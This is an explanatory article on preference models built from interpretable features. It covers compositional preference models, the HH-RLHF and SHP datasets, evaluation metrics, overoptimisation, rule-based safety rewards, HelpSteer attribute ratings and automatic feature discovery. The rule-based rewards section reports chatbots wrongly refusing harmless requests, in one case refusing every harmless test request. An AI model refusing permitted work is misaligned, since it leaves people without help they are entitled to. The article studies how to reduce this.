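# Preference models built from interpretable features: expert-crafted and automatically discovered

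## What a preference model is, and what it means to build one from features

A preference model, which many papers call a "reward model", is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of language models use the score as a stand-in for a human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, the language model writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses that score well. A developer can also skip the training and use the scores to choose among several drafts.

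Most preference models are large neural networks with one output and no parts that a person could inspect. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) proposed an alternative, the compositional preference model, which scores a response using a weighted sum of named properties, such as whether it is factually correct and gives enough detail. Go and colleagues wrote the list of properties by hand. Later groups have built procedures that draw up such a list from data.

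### Preference data and the standard model

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response won. The labels often come from paid annotators, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic task checkers as sources. The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of judges. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which the two responses to every prompt are either both secular or both traditional in outlook. The labels in such a dataset cannot show which outlook people prefer, however many are collected.

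To build a standard preference model, a developer takes a pre-trained language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and fine-tunes the whole network on the comparisons. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for reward models. If the model gives the two responses scores s₁ and s₂, then

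P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if response 1 won and 1.31 if it lost. Minimizing the sum of these penalties over the dataset amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Adding 10 to both scores would leave their difference unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers usually shift the scores to average zero.

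The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it holds up fairly well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked how often people preferred the higher-scored response at each size of score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers don't need accurate probabilities, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order.

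### Two complaints about a single score

One of Go and colleagues' two complaints about the standard model is that a single number does not explain why a response won. For example, Bai and colleagues report a case in which their preference models compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The other was fluent and official-sounding but contained errors, including the wrong total number of electors, and the models strongly preferred it. The researchers suspected that the models failed because the material was unfamiliar, since people had written the bad answer and the models had trained only on machine-written text. But the score alone can't confirm this, and the models may have been rewarding length, confidence, or the mention of a government website.

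The other complaint is that a flexible model can fit accidental patterns in its training data. Such a pattern may do little damage while the model only ranks ordinary responses, but it becomes a problem when training or search optimizes hard for the score, because responses that show the pattern to excess then score highest. Movva and colleagues found a possible example in one widely used dataset, where annotators tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. The annotators may have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their labels that every admission of doubt is bad.

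### Features, scorers and the weighted sum

A feature is a property of a response to a prompt, stated in words and given a number. For example, "is factually correct" becomes a feature once a scorer rates each response on it, say from 1 to 10. Go and colleagues use a general-purpose language model as the scorer, which receives the prompt, the response and the wording of the feature and returns a rating. The preference score is a linear combination of the ratings, meaning the sum of each rating times a fixed weight, called its coefficient.

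Suppose a model has just two features, correctness with a coefficient of 0.8 and detail with a coefficient of 0.3, and responses are rated on a scale where 0 is average. Response A is rated 1.0 on correctness and −0.5 on detail, so it scores 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Response B is rated −0.5 and 1.5, so it scores −0.40 + 0.45 = 0.05. The gap is 0.60, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a 65% chance that people prefer A. A standard preference model would also produce such a probability, but here the gap can be broken down by feature, with correctness contributing 1.2 in favour of A and detail contributing 0.6 against it. Anyone who thinks the model undervalues detail can dispute the 0.3 coefficient directly.

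As before, logistic regression fits the coefficients to the labels, but there are far fewer values to learn. The standard model in the experiments of Go and colleagues had 3 billion parameters, all of which fine-tuning could change, while their feature model had 14 coefficients. A model with so few coefficients has little capacity to memorise accidental patterns in a dataset, which is the argument for expecting it to resist exploitation. But that argument doesn't cover the scorer, which is still a neural network even though the weighted sum is readable. A response that the scorer wrongly rates as highly correct will raise the total just as a correct one would. A short list of features can also leave out something that people care about, and adjusting the coefficients can't add it.

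### Who names the features, what scores them, and what the labels do

Describing these models as "automatic" or "unsupervised" tends to conflate three decisions that a designer can make separately: who or what names the features, what scores each response on them, and whether the preference labels help find the features or are used only afterwards, to set the weights.

In *Dataset Featurization*, for example, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) kept the prompted scorer and weighted sum of Go and colleagues and replaced only the hand-written list of features. A language-model procedure extracted the new list from the responses. Movva and colleagues changed the scoring as well. Their feature values come from an internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes to stand for a text. A small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this representation into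 separate units, and a language model then describes each unit in words. Both groups used the labels to weight the features. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method from Findeis and colleagues, uses the labels earlier, to select principles that agree with the annotators' choices.

| Method | Who names the features | What scores a response | What the labels do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | Researchers | Prompted language model | Set the weights |
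| Bravansky and colleagues | Automatic procedure | Prompted language model | Set the weights |
| Movva and colleagues | Automatic procedure | Internal representation | Set the weights |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Automatic procedure | Prompted language model | Help to find the features |

The role of the labels is the easiest of these to overlook. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways in which its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict the label. A search without labels finds measurable preferences, many of which may not have mattered to any annotator. Using the labels directs the search to differences that predict the choice, but it can also pick up the same accidental patterns that affect standard models. Bravansky and colleagues work without labels partly to avoid this bias. However, their method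 still depends on the labels to some extent, because they extracted features from 1,000 preferred responses in each dataset, and the labels determined which responses were preferred.

### The two datasets

The main comparison between hand-written and extracted features uses two datasets. One is HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, most of them with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two machine-written responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, and later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons.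 The feature comparison uses the helpfulness data.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and the labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The researchers didn't expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred responses with broken web links. A model that predicts such labels well has learned what these people chose under these conditions, which differs from what is true or useful.

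The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 comparisons, each between two replies to the same Reddit post. The posts come from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. People wrote all the replies, and the preference labels come from Reddit votes rather than hired judges. Early replies collect more votes because more people see them, so a high score alone is weak evidence that readers preferred a reply. SHP therefore counts a reply as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still has the higher score, since visibility cannot easily explain that result.

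Votes are distorted too, because Reddit displays the running score and people tend to vote with the crowd. Stanford also warns that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised a reply's chances of being preferred on Reddit and lowered them in HH-RLHF, so a coefficient for humour would change sign from one dataset to the other. More generally, coefficients describe the preferences of a particular group of judges for a particular kind of text.

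### How researchers measure a preference model

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used to fit the model) in which the model gives a higher score to the response people preferred. Random guessing yields 50%. The measure ignores the size of the score difference, so a narrow correct prediction counts as much as a confident one. No model can reach 100% with labels as noisy as those above.

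AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For preferences, a positive case is a pair in which the first response won, and a negative case is a pair in which it lost. AUC is then the probability that the model predicts a first-response win more strongly for a random positive pair than for a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUC compares predictions across different pairs, it is higher when the model is more confident where confidence is warranted, so an AUC of 0.67 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 67%.

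Both measures use existing responses, but a preference model is meant to steer new ones. The simplest way to test how well it does this is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from a language model and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. Selection is stronger when n is larger. Researchers often express the strength of selection as a KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses have moved from the language model's ordinary output. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16 and 4.5 when n is 256.

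Win rate measures how often a judge prefers the response selected by the preference model to one chosen at random from the same batch. A preference model that selected no better than chance would score 50%. Both Go and colleagues and Bravansky and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so their win rates are evidence about human preferences only to the extent that the judge's choices match people's.

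Overoptimisation occurs when selection or training pushes so hard on the score that true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with an artificial setup that later studies have copied. A large "gold" preference model labelled the data in place of human judges, and smaller "proxy" models learned from those labels. As the researchers selected harder for responses with high proxy scores, the gold score rose at first and then declined. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls with further selection.

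Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, but the problem persists in newer ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, and asked how much optimisation a given quantity of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, and ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the maximum gain by less than a third, so adding labels is a slow remedy. But the theory behind the rule treats comparisons as the only source of information about which responses are good, whereas a feature model also draws on its scorer, which learned something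 about correctness and clarity before it was given any labels.

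## Building the model from expert-crafted features

Go and colleagues started from 13 properties that they believed people weigh when choosing between two responses, and wrote a question about each. They recommend choosing properties that are diverse enough to cover what makes a response preferable and that overlap little. They also used the length of the response in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which they found helpful on SHP. A program counts the tokens, so length needs no scorer. They used the same 14 features for both datasets.

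### How the scorer rates a response

Each of the 13 features described in words has its own prompt, so rating one response takes 13 queries. Each query is used to rate the response for one property with a single number from 1 to 10, and the prompt includes a short description of each end of the scale. For factuality, 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and 10 means "fully correct".

Go and colleagues ran the procedure with two scorers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version) and Flan-T5-XL (an open model with 3 billion parameters). They always took the scorer's most probable answer, which removes randomness from the ratings. The features below are in their original wording, with the coefficients fitted on HH-RLHF using GPT-3.5 as the scorer.

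| Feature | The scorer judges whether the reply... | A rating of 10 means | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | is helpful for the original poster | very helpful | 0.246 |
| Enough detail | provides enough detail to be helpful | very detailed | 0.235 |
| Factuality | is factually correct | fully correct | 0.187 |
| Readability | is easy to read and not too technical | very easy to read | 0.184 |
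| Length | (a token count, with no question) | – | 0.101 |
| Specificity | is specific enough | very specific | 0.094 |
| Bias | is biased or one-sided | not biased at all | 0.086 |
| Relevance | is relevant to the question | very relevant | 0.071 |
| Ease of understanding | is easy to understand | very easy to understand | 0.069 |
| Context | fails to consider the poster's context | takes the context into account | 0.043 |
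| Excess length | is too long | not too long | 0.016 |
| Repetition | is repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 |
| Intent | understands the poster's intent | perfect understanding | −0.008 |
| Individual preferences | fails to consider the poster's preferences | takes the preferences into account | −0.056 |

### Fitting the coefficients

Raw ratings are hard to compare across features because a scorer may use the whole scale for one feature and only a few values for another. Go and colleagues therefore standardised each feature's ratings by subtracting the average rating in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardised rating of 0 is average, and a rating of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

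The average and standard deviation of the ratings can be estimated from the published examples. The factuality values from GPT-3.5 come in steps of 0.28, with nine steps between the lowest and the highest, so the lowest must be a rating of 1 and the highest a rating of 10. That puts the average rating at about 4 and the standard deviation at about 3.5 points. A rating of 10 therefore becomes (10 − 4)/3.5, or about 1.7.

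Each response is now a list of 14 numbers. For every pair in the training data, Go and colleagues subtracted one list from the other and used logistic regression to predict the winner from a weighted sum of the differences:

D = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + ... + λ₁₄d₁₄

Here d is the difference between the two responses on a feature, and λ is that feature's coefficient. D replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A single response's score is the same weighted sum applied to its own standardised feature values, so a response that is average on every feature scores 0.

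The researchers sampled 20,000 single-turn comparisons from each dataset. To select only the most important features, they added regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. They chose its type and strength by five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting the model on four fifths of the training data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth has been used for testing.

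### A worked example

In one published example, a user asked what they could create with Java programming. Reply 1 explained that Java is a programming language for creating applications that run on a computer. Reply 2 was the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 rated both replies. Go and colleagues published the standardised values for five features.

| Feature | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
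|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

The contributions sum to 0.93, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 72% chance that people prefer reply 1. This calculation leaves out the other nine features. One of them, length, would raise the probability because reply 1 is longer and its coefficient is positive.

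Helpfulness and detail have larger coefficients, but factuality accounts for almost half of the total because GPT-3.5 gave the two replies very different factuality ratings, 10 and 2 on the original scale. A coefficient gives the effect of a one-unit difference, so it cannot show which feature mattered most for a particular pair.

A 72% chance may seem low for such a lopsided pair. Noisy labels are one likely cause. When annotators often choose the worse response, logistic regression fits smaller coefficients, which moves all its predictions towards 50%.

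The published examples also include a scoring mistake by GPT-3.5. A user asked about the history of the Mona Lisa. One reply correctly named Leonardo da Vinci and the Louvre, while the other credited the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave both replies the same high rating for detail, even though the false reply's details were invented. It also rated the false reply 5 out of 10 for factuality, which is above average for the dataset (a standardised value of 0.278). The correct reply still wins by 0.76 on these five features because its ratings for factuality, helpfulness and context were higher.

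### Using the score to choose responses

Go and colleagues measured win rates by best-of-n sampling, drawing 16 responses to each prompt from Flan-T5-Large, a small language model. Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, was the judge. Language-model judges tend to favour the response presented first, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

| Preference model | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP win rate |
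|---|---|---|
| CPM, GPT-3.5 scorer | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| CPM, Flan-T5 scorer | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard model | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Externally trained reference model | 0.829 | 0.619 |

The fairest comparison is between the standard model and the CPM with the Flan-T5 scorer, because both use Flan-T5-XL and the same preference data. On HH-RLHF, the CPM leads by 0.154, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, it leads by 0.016 and the standard errors are around 0.04, so the experiment found no reliable advantage.

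The GPT-3.5 version did better on both datasets, but GPT-3.5 is more powerful than Flan-T5, and Go and colleagues ran that test only once, compared with ten times for the others. They also tried Flan-T5 scorers ranging from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and the win rate rose steadily with size. Both results suggest that a better scorer makes a better preference model.

The reference models are standard preference models that other developers trained on much larger datasets, one including HH-RLHF and the other including SHP. They matched the best CPM on HH-RLHF and came close to it on SHP. A single-output model can therefore select good responses if it has enough data, so the case for hand-written features is strongest when comparison data is scarce.

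Some of the CPM's lead may also come from the wording of the judge's prompt. It told Claude 2 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the CPM has a feature for each. Go and colleagues avoided using GPT-3.5 as the judge in case it favoured responses that it had itself rated highly, but they acknowledge that they did not check the results with human judges.

### How much the list and the wording matter

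Go and colleagues tested how many features the model needs by adding them in stages, using the Flan-T5 scorer on HH-RLHF. They began with helpfulness, a holistic judgement close to what the model is meant to predict, then added the others roughly in order of importance. The win rate was 0.707 with one feature, 0.715 with three, 0.754 with six, 0.735 with ten and 0.742 with all 14. The standard errors range from 0.024 to 0.038, so the differences could easily be noise.

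The most informative result is for the model with only one feature, helpfulness. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which of 16 responses comes first, so the preference labels could only have determined whether a high rating was good or bad. Yet this model beat the standard one by 0.119, most of the full CPM's lead of 0.154. On this evidence, using a general-purpose language model to rate responses contributed more than splitting the rating into several features. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small to train a robust standard model, whereas a prompted model draws on what it learned from a huge body of text.

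They attribute the slight drop between six and 14 features to overlap among the features, most of which are positively correlated. Overlap also makes the coefficients harder to interpret. In the Flan-T5 version, the coefficient is 0.124 for ease of understanding and −0.120 for readability. Readability's coefficient is probably negative because the two ratings are so similar that the regression is using one to correct the other, rather than because annotators disliked readable replies.

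Overlap does more harm when a designer has no preference labels to fit the coefficients. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, studied checklists in which a language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and note that existing methods commonly weight every criterion equally. In one of their cases, a wrong answer about the capital of France outscored the correct one because it had a heading and a friendly closing. In another, a response got credit three times for one recommendation because three criteria described the same thing. Logistic regression can reduce both problems by giving minor criteria small coefficients and dividing the weight among duplicates.

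Some of the CPM's questions also have survey-design faults. In five of the 13, a high score means the answer to the question is no. For example, the scorer must judge whether a reply "is biased or one-sided" and give it a 10 if it is not. A scorer that pays more attention to the question than to the scale will rate in the wrong direction. The feature's name can also mislead people, since a positive coefficient for "biased" looks like a preference for bias but means the opposite. The readability question combines ease of reading with technical level. The descriptions refer to "the original poster", a forum term that suits SHP but not the chatbot conversations in HH-RLHF.

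Go and colleagues tested whether wording matters by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the descriptions. The win rate was 0.717 with the new wording and 0.742 with the old, a difference within the margin of error. The paraphrases also corrected three of the five reversed questions. For instance, "is too long" became "is concise and avoids unnecessary length". These corrections brought no visible gain in the win rate. This is less surprising given how well helpfulness did alone, because a model that relies on a few broad judgements can do well despite poor wording elsewhere. The wording matters more to someone who wants to interpret the individual coefficients.

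### Rules about safety behaviour

The CPM's features are general impressions of quality. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI used a similar weighted sum to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones or lecturing the user. This problem is narrower, and experts could write down the correct behaviour in advance. Human preference data had caused problems because annotators filled gaps in their instructions with their own judgement. When ranking responses about self-harm, for example, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

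OpenAI's researchers divided the desired behaviour into propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model, called the grader, reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities are the features. The researchers also combined the propositions into five broader categories, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and used the probability of each category as a further feature. This gave 18 to 23 features in total, depending on whether the right behaviour was a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance.

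The weighted sum of these features doesn't replace the standard preference model. It is an addition to one that OpenAI trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ... + wₙφₙ

where φ is a feature and w its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers needed examples of better and worse behaviour, and they had a language model write them. A request that calls for a firm refusal might have one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one response containing the forbidden material. The written rules determine the ranking. For each pair, the fitting procedure applies a hinge loss:

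loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

The loss is zero when the better response's combined score is at least 1 point higher than the worse one's. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to a response that explains how to commit a crime and 1 point to a proper refusal. The refusal's rule-based score must then be at least 3 points higher than the other response's for the loss to be zero. Fitting therefore pushes the weights towards values that correct the helpfulness model's errors.

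Experts supply both the features and the preferences, and no annotator's choice affects the weights. The researchers labelled just 518 responses by hand, to check and improve the grader's prompts. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of behaviour were enough. When the researchers instead set the weights by hand, at even intervals from 1 for ideal responses to −1 for disallowed ones, the resulting chatbots generally refused more safe requests.

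For the main test, the researchers trained chatbots comparable in size to GPT-4 and judged the responses themselves, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The chatbot trained on human safety data produced nothing unsafe but wrongly refused 15% of harmless requests. The one trained with rule-based rewards gave safe responses 97.3% of the time and wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless requests. The F1 score, which averages the percentage of safe responses and the percentage of harmless requests not wrongly refused in a way that penalises imbalance, was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human data. The simplest baseline, a chatbot with no safety training of either sort, scored 95.8, so the rules' advantage over it was little more than the margin of error.

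The human data also had too few comparisons in which refusing a harmless request was the worse response, so in a first attempt the chatbot refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues repaired the data before running the comparison above. They argue that rules are less vulnerable to such gaps, because a rule penalises a needless refusal whenever one occurs in training. That is an advantage, but it also means the difference between 97.1 and 91.7 depends partly on how well one team collected one human dataset.

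The method needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly, two smaller ones judged 75% and 68% correctly, and the smallest managed 44%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Chatbots trained with weaker graders refused harmless requests more often. The propositions must also be easy to judge. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where they suggest using rules for simple requirements and human preferences for the rest.

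Later systems rely more on explicit rules. *SafeGRPO* (2025), a method for models that process images as well as text, uses no learned preference model. Its reward combines checks on the output's format, the safety labels the model gives its inputs, and whether its behaviour matches those labels. A response in the wrong format gets no credit for safety. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues described grading by explicit criteria as a prevalent way to evaluate open-ended responses, and said that developers also use it for training, often with criteria written for each prompt.

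### Attribute ratings from people

In the CPM and in OpenAI's method, a prompted language model supplies the feature values. A model can also be trained to predict ratings collected from people. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from Nvidia, did this with five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 1,000 annotators rated pairs of responses to 10,681 prompts from 0 to 4 on each attribute, with at least three people rating each response. The researchers then trained a large language model with five outputs, one per attribute, to predict the ratings.

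Careful annotation was expensive, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all the annotations. In the final data, agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

To obtain a single score, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five outputs:

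score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a public test of preference models with 2,985 comparisons. They did not fit the weights to preference labels from their own annotators. Their largest model topped the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024 with 92.0%, but this score is not an independent check on the weights, which were chosen using the same prompts. The benefit of the data is clearer, since a 70-billion-parameter model reached 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF.

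Some of the formula's features add little information. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so most responses get nearly the same score on both. Coherence varies little and averages 3.6 out of 4, because modern language models rarely write incoherently.

Four months later, some of the same researchers tested whether the extra attributes improved accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the same 70-billion-parameter base to train one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute model scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the helpfulness model scored 93.0%. As with the CPM, one holistic judgement did about as well as the full list.

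Annotators had also recorded which of the two responses they preferred and by how much. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one response, so a five-point scale misses distinctions that people can make. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on these preferences scored 94.1%, the best result on the leaderboard at the time, but its scores were harder to interpret. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means "perfectly helpful", whereas the new model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to scores for other responses to the same prompt.

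Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), continued in that direction. It contains more than 40,000 overall preferences, each with a one- or two-sentence justification, and no attribute ratings. The justifications record why an annotator chose a response, but the resulting preference model gives a single score with no named parts. It scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test, about ten points above earlier models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues no longer considered RewardBench useful, partly because the best models exceeded 95% on it and partly because some of its correct and incorrect answers differ in formatting. Both problems make the gap between 92.4% and 93.0% harder to interpret.

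*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) later used the HelpSteer2 attribute ratings to test how well a model can adjust its choices to different targets, each defined by a different combination of attributes. A single score could not be used this way. One user might want short, simple answers and another long, technical ones, and a fixed set of weights would have to favour one of them.

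## Finding features by asking a language model to describe the data

A hand-written list can only contain properties that its writers thought of. Bravansky and colleagues published a procedure in February 2025 that instead has a language model describe a sample of texts, then keeps the descriptions that best help a second language model predict those texts. They ran it separately on HH-RLHF and SHP, using 1,000 preferred responses from each, and got 50 features per dataset.

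### Proposing candidates and removing duplicates

In the first stage, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compares each response with five others drawn at random from the sample. It lists five features that distinguish the response from the others, each in ten words or fewer. The prompt suggests areas to consider, such as content, structure, tone, length and vocabulary. Each feature must describe the selected response without mentioning the others. A thousand responses yield 5,000 candidate features.

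Many candidates mean nearly the same thing, so only some are kept. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, with similar phrases getting similar numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, uses these numbers to sort the candidates into 1,000 groups, and one randomly chosen candidate from each group is kept.

GPT-4o next marks every remaining feature true or false for every response, and must choose even when unsure. At ten features per query, each dataset requires a million judgements, or 100,000 queries. Bravansky and colleagues then drop any feature that is true of fewer than 5% of the responses (50 here).

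### Choosing features that help predict the text

The last stage relies on the idea that an informative description of a text should make the text easier to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. For a text x of T tokens,

PPL(x | φ(x)) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ ... xₜ₋₁, φ(x)))

where φ(x) is the list of features that are true of the text, and p is the probability that the language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The score for a whole dataset D of N texts is the plain average:

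PPL(D | φ) = (1/N) × Σ PPL(xₙ | φ(xₙ))

Averaging perplexity over texts rather than tokens keeps long responses from dominating the result. It also gives more weight to responses that are hard to predict, because a 10% improvement lowers a perplexity of 50 by 5 points but a perplexity of 10 by only 1.

The probabilities come from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its prompt contains an example instruction and response, then the instruction that led to the text being scored, then the features that are true of that text, phrased as rules for the new response. The researchers select features greedily, adding one at a time and always choosing the one that most lowers the average perplexity given those already chosen.

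In an invented example of one step, with four responses and two candidate features, "gives cooking instructions" is true only of response A, and "is polite" is true of B, C and D.

| Response | Current perplexity | With "gives cooking instructions" | With "is polite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 11 | 9.5 | 10.25 |

The search selects the cooking feature, although it lowers the perplexity of only one response. The prompt includes only features that are true of the response, so the other three perplexities stay the same and don't need to be recalculated. The next step starts from an average perplexity of 9.5 and tests every remaining candidate, including "is polite" again. The search stops when it has enough features or when no candidate lowers the average.

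The paper's main text and formula both look for the lowest perplexity, but its pseudocode reverses the comparison. It keeps a candidate when the perplexity is higher than the best so far and continues only while perplexity rises, which would select the least helpful features.

A misprint is the more likely explanation, because the selection stage improved the results in a separate test. Bravansky and colleagues ran the procedure on encyclopedia entries, New York Times articles and Amazon reviews that already had category labels, and measured how well a simple classifier predicted the category from the features alone. With ten selected features, the classifier was right for 73.1% of the newspaper articles, compared with 63.3% for ten features drawn at random from the clusters. For the reviews, the accuracies were 62.8% and 44.5%. Choosing the worst features would be unlikely to produce such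 gains, but anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction of the inequality in the released code.

The gains were much smaller with 50 features (86.5% against 84.7% for the newspaper articles), so careful selection matters most when the list must be short. The test's categories are also mostly topics, which suits the method because a text's topic strongly affects its words. Whether people prefer a response may have little effect on how predictable its words are.

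### Turning true-or-false features into ratings

The compositional preference model uses ratings from 1 to 10, so Bravansky and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each end of the scale for each feature. The example in the prompt was "ends suddenly, creating confusion", with "ends smoothly and conclusively" as the minimum and "ends very suddenly" as the maximum. A scorer (GPT-4 in the main text, GPT-4o in the appendix) then rated each response on five features per query, whereas Go and colleagues used a separate query for each feature.

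Converting a true-or-false feature to a scale can change what it means. "Focuses on personal convenience and flexibility" originally described the subject of a reply, but its scale runs from "inconvenient and inflexible" to "highly convenient and extremely flexible", which is a different property. The scale for "Uses a direct refusal" runs from a polite refusal to a harsh one, so a response that answers the question has no natural place on it. The repetition scale runs from too little emphasis at 1 to redundancy at 10, so both ends are faults. The selection stage used only the true-or-false versions, so it did not test any of these scales.

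The researchers then excluded from the preference model any feature whose ratings had a standard deviation below 1, because they considered such features too generic. If 99% of responses get a 10 and the rest get a 1, the standard deviation is 0.9 and the feature is excluded. If 98% get a 10, it is 1.3 and the feature is kept. This check complements the 5% rule, which removes features that are rarely true but keeps those that are almost always true. However, it comes after the near-universal features have taken up places among the 50. The published lists do not mark which features it removed.

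### Broad features and accidental ones

Some of the resulting features could have come from a researcher's list, while others seem to be relics of particular texts in the sample.

| Dataset | Broad features | Accidental features |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | "is longer and more detailed"; "is structured with clear, distinct sections"; "includes a request for clarification" | "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits"; "lacks technical details about fire ignition methods"; "lacks the phrase 'or severely impaired in some way'" |
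| SHP | "provides minimal detail and context"; "includes specific examples and scenarios"; "employs a playful and whimsical tone" | "lacks a question mark in the title"; "provides more vivid imagery of baking issues"; "highlights thinkers' willingness to embrace pessimism" |

The accidental feature about fire ignition was the second one chosen for HH-RLHF, so not all of the accidental features were late additions.

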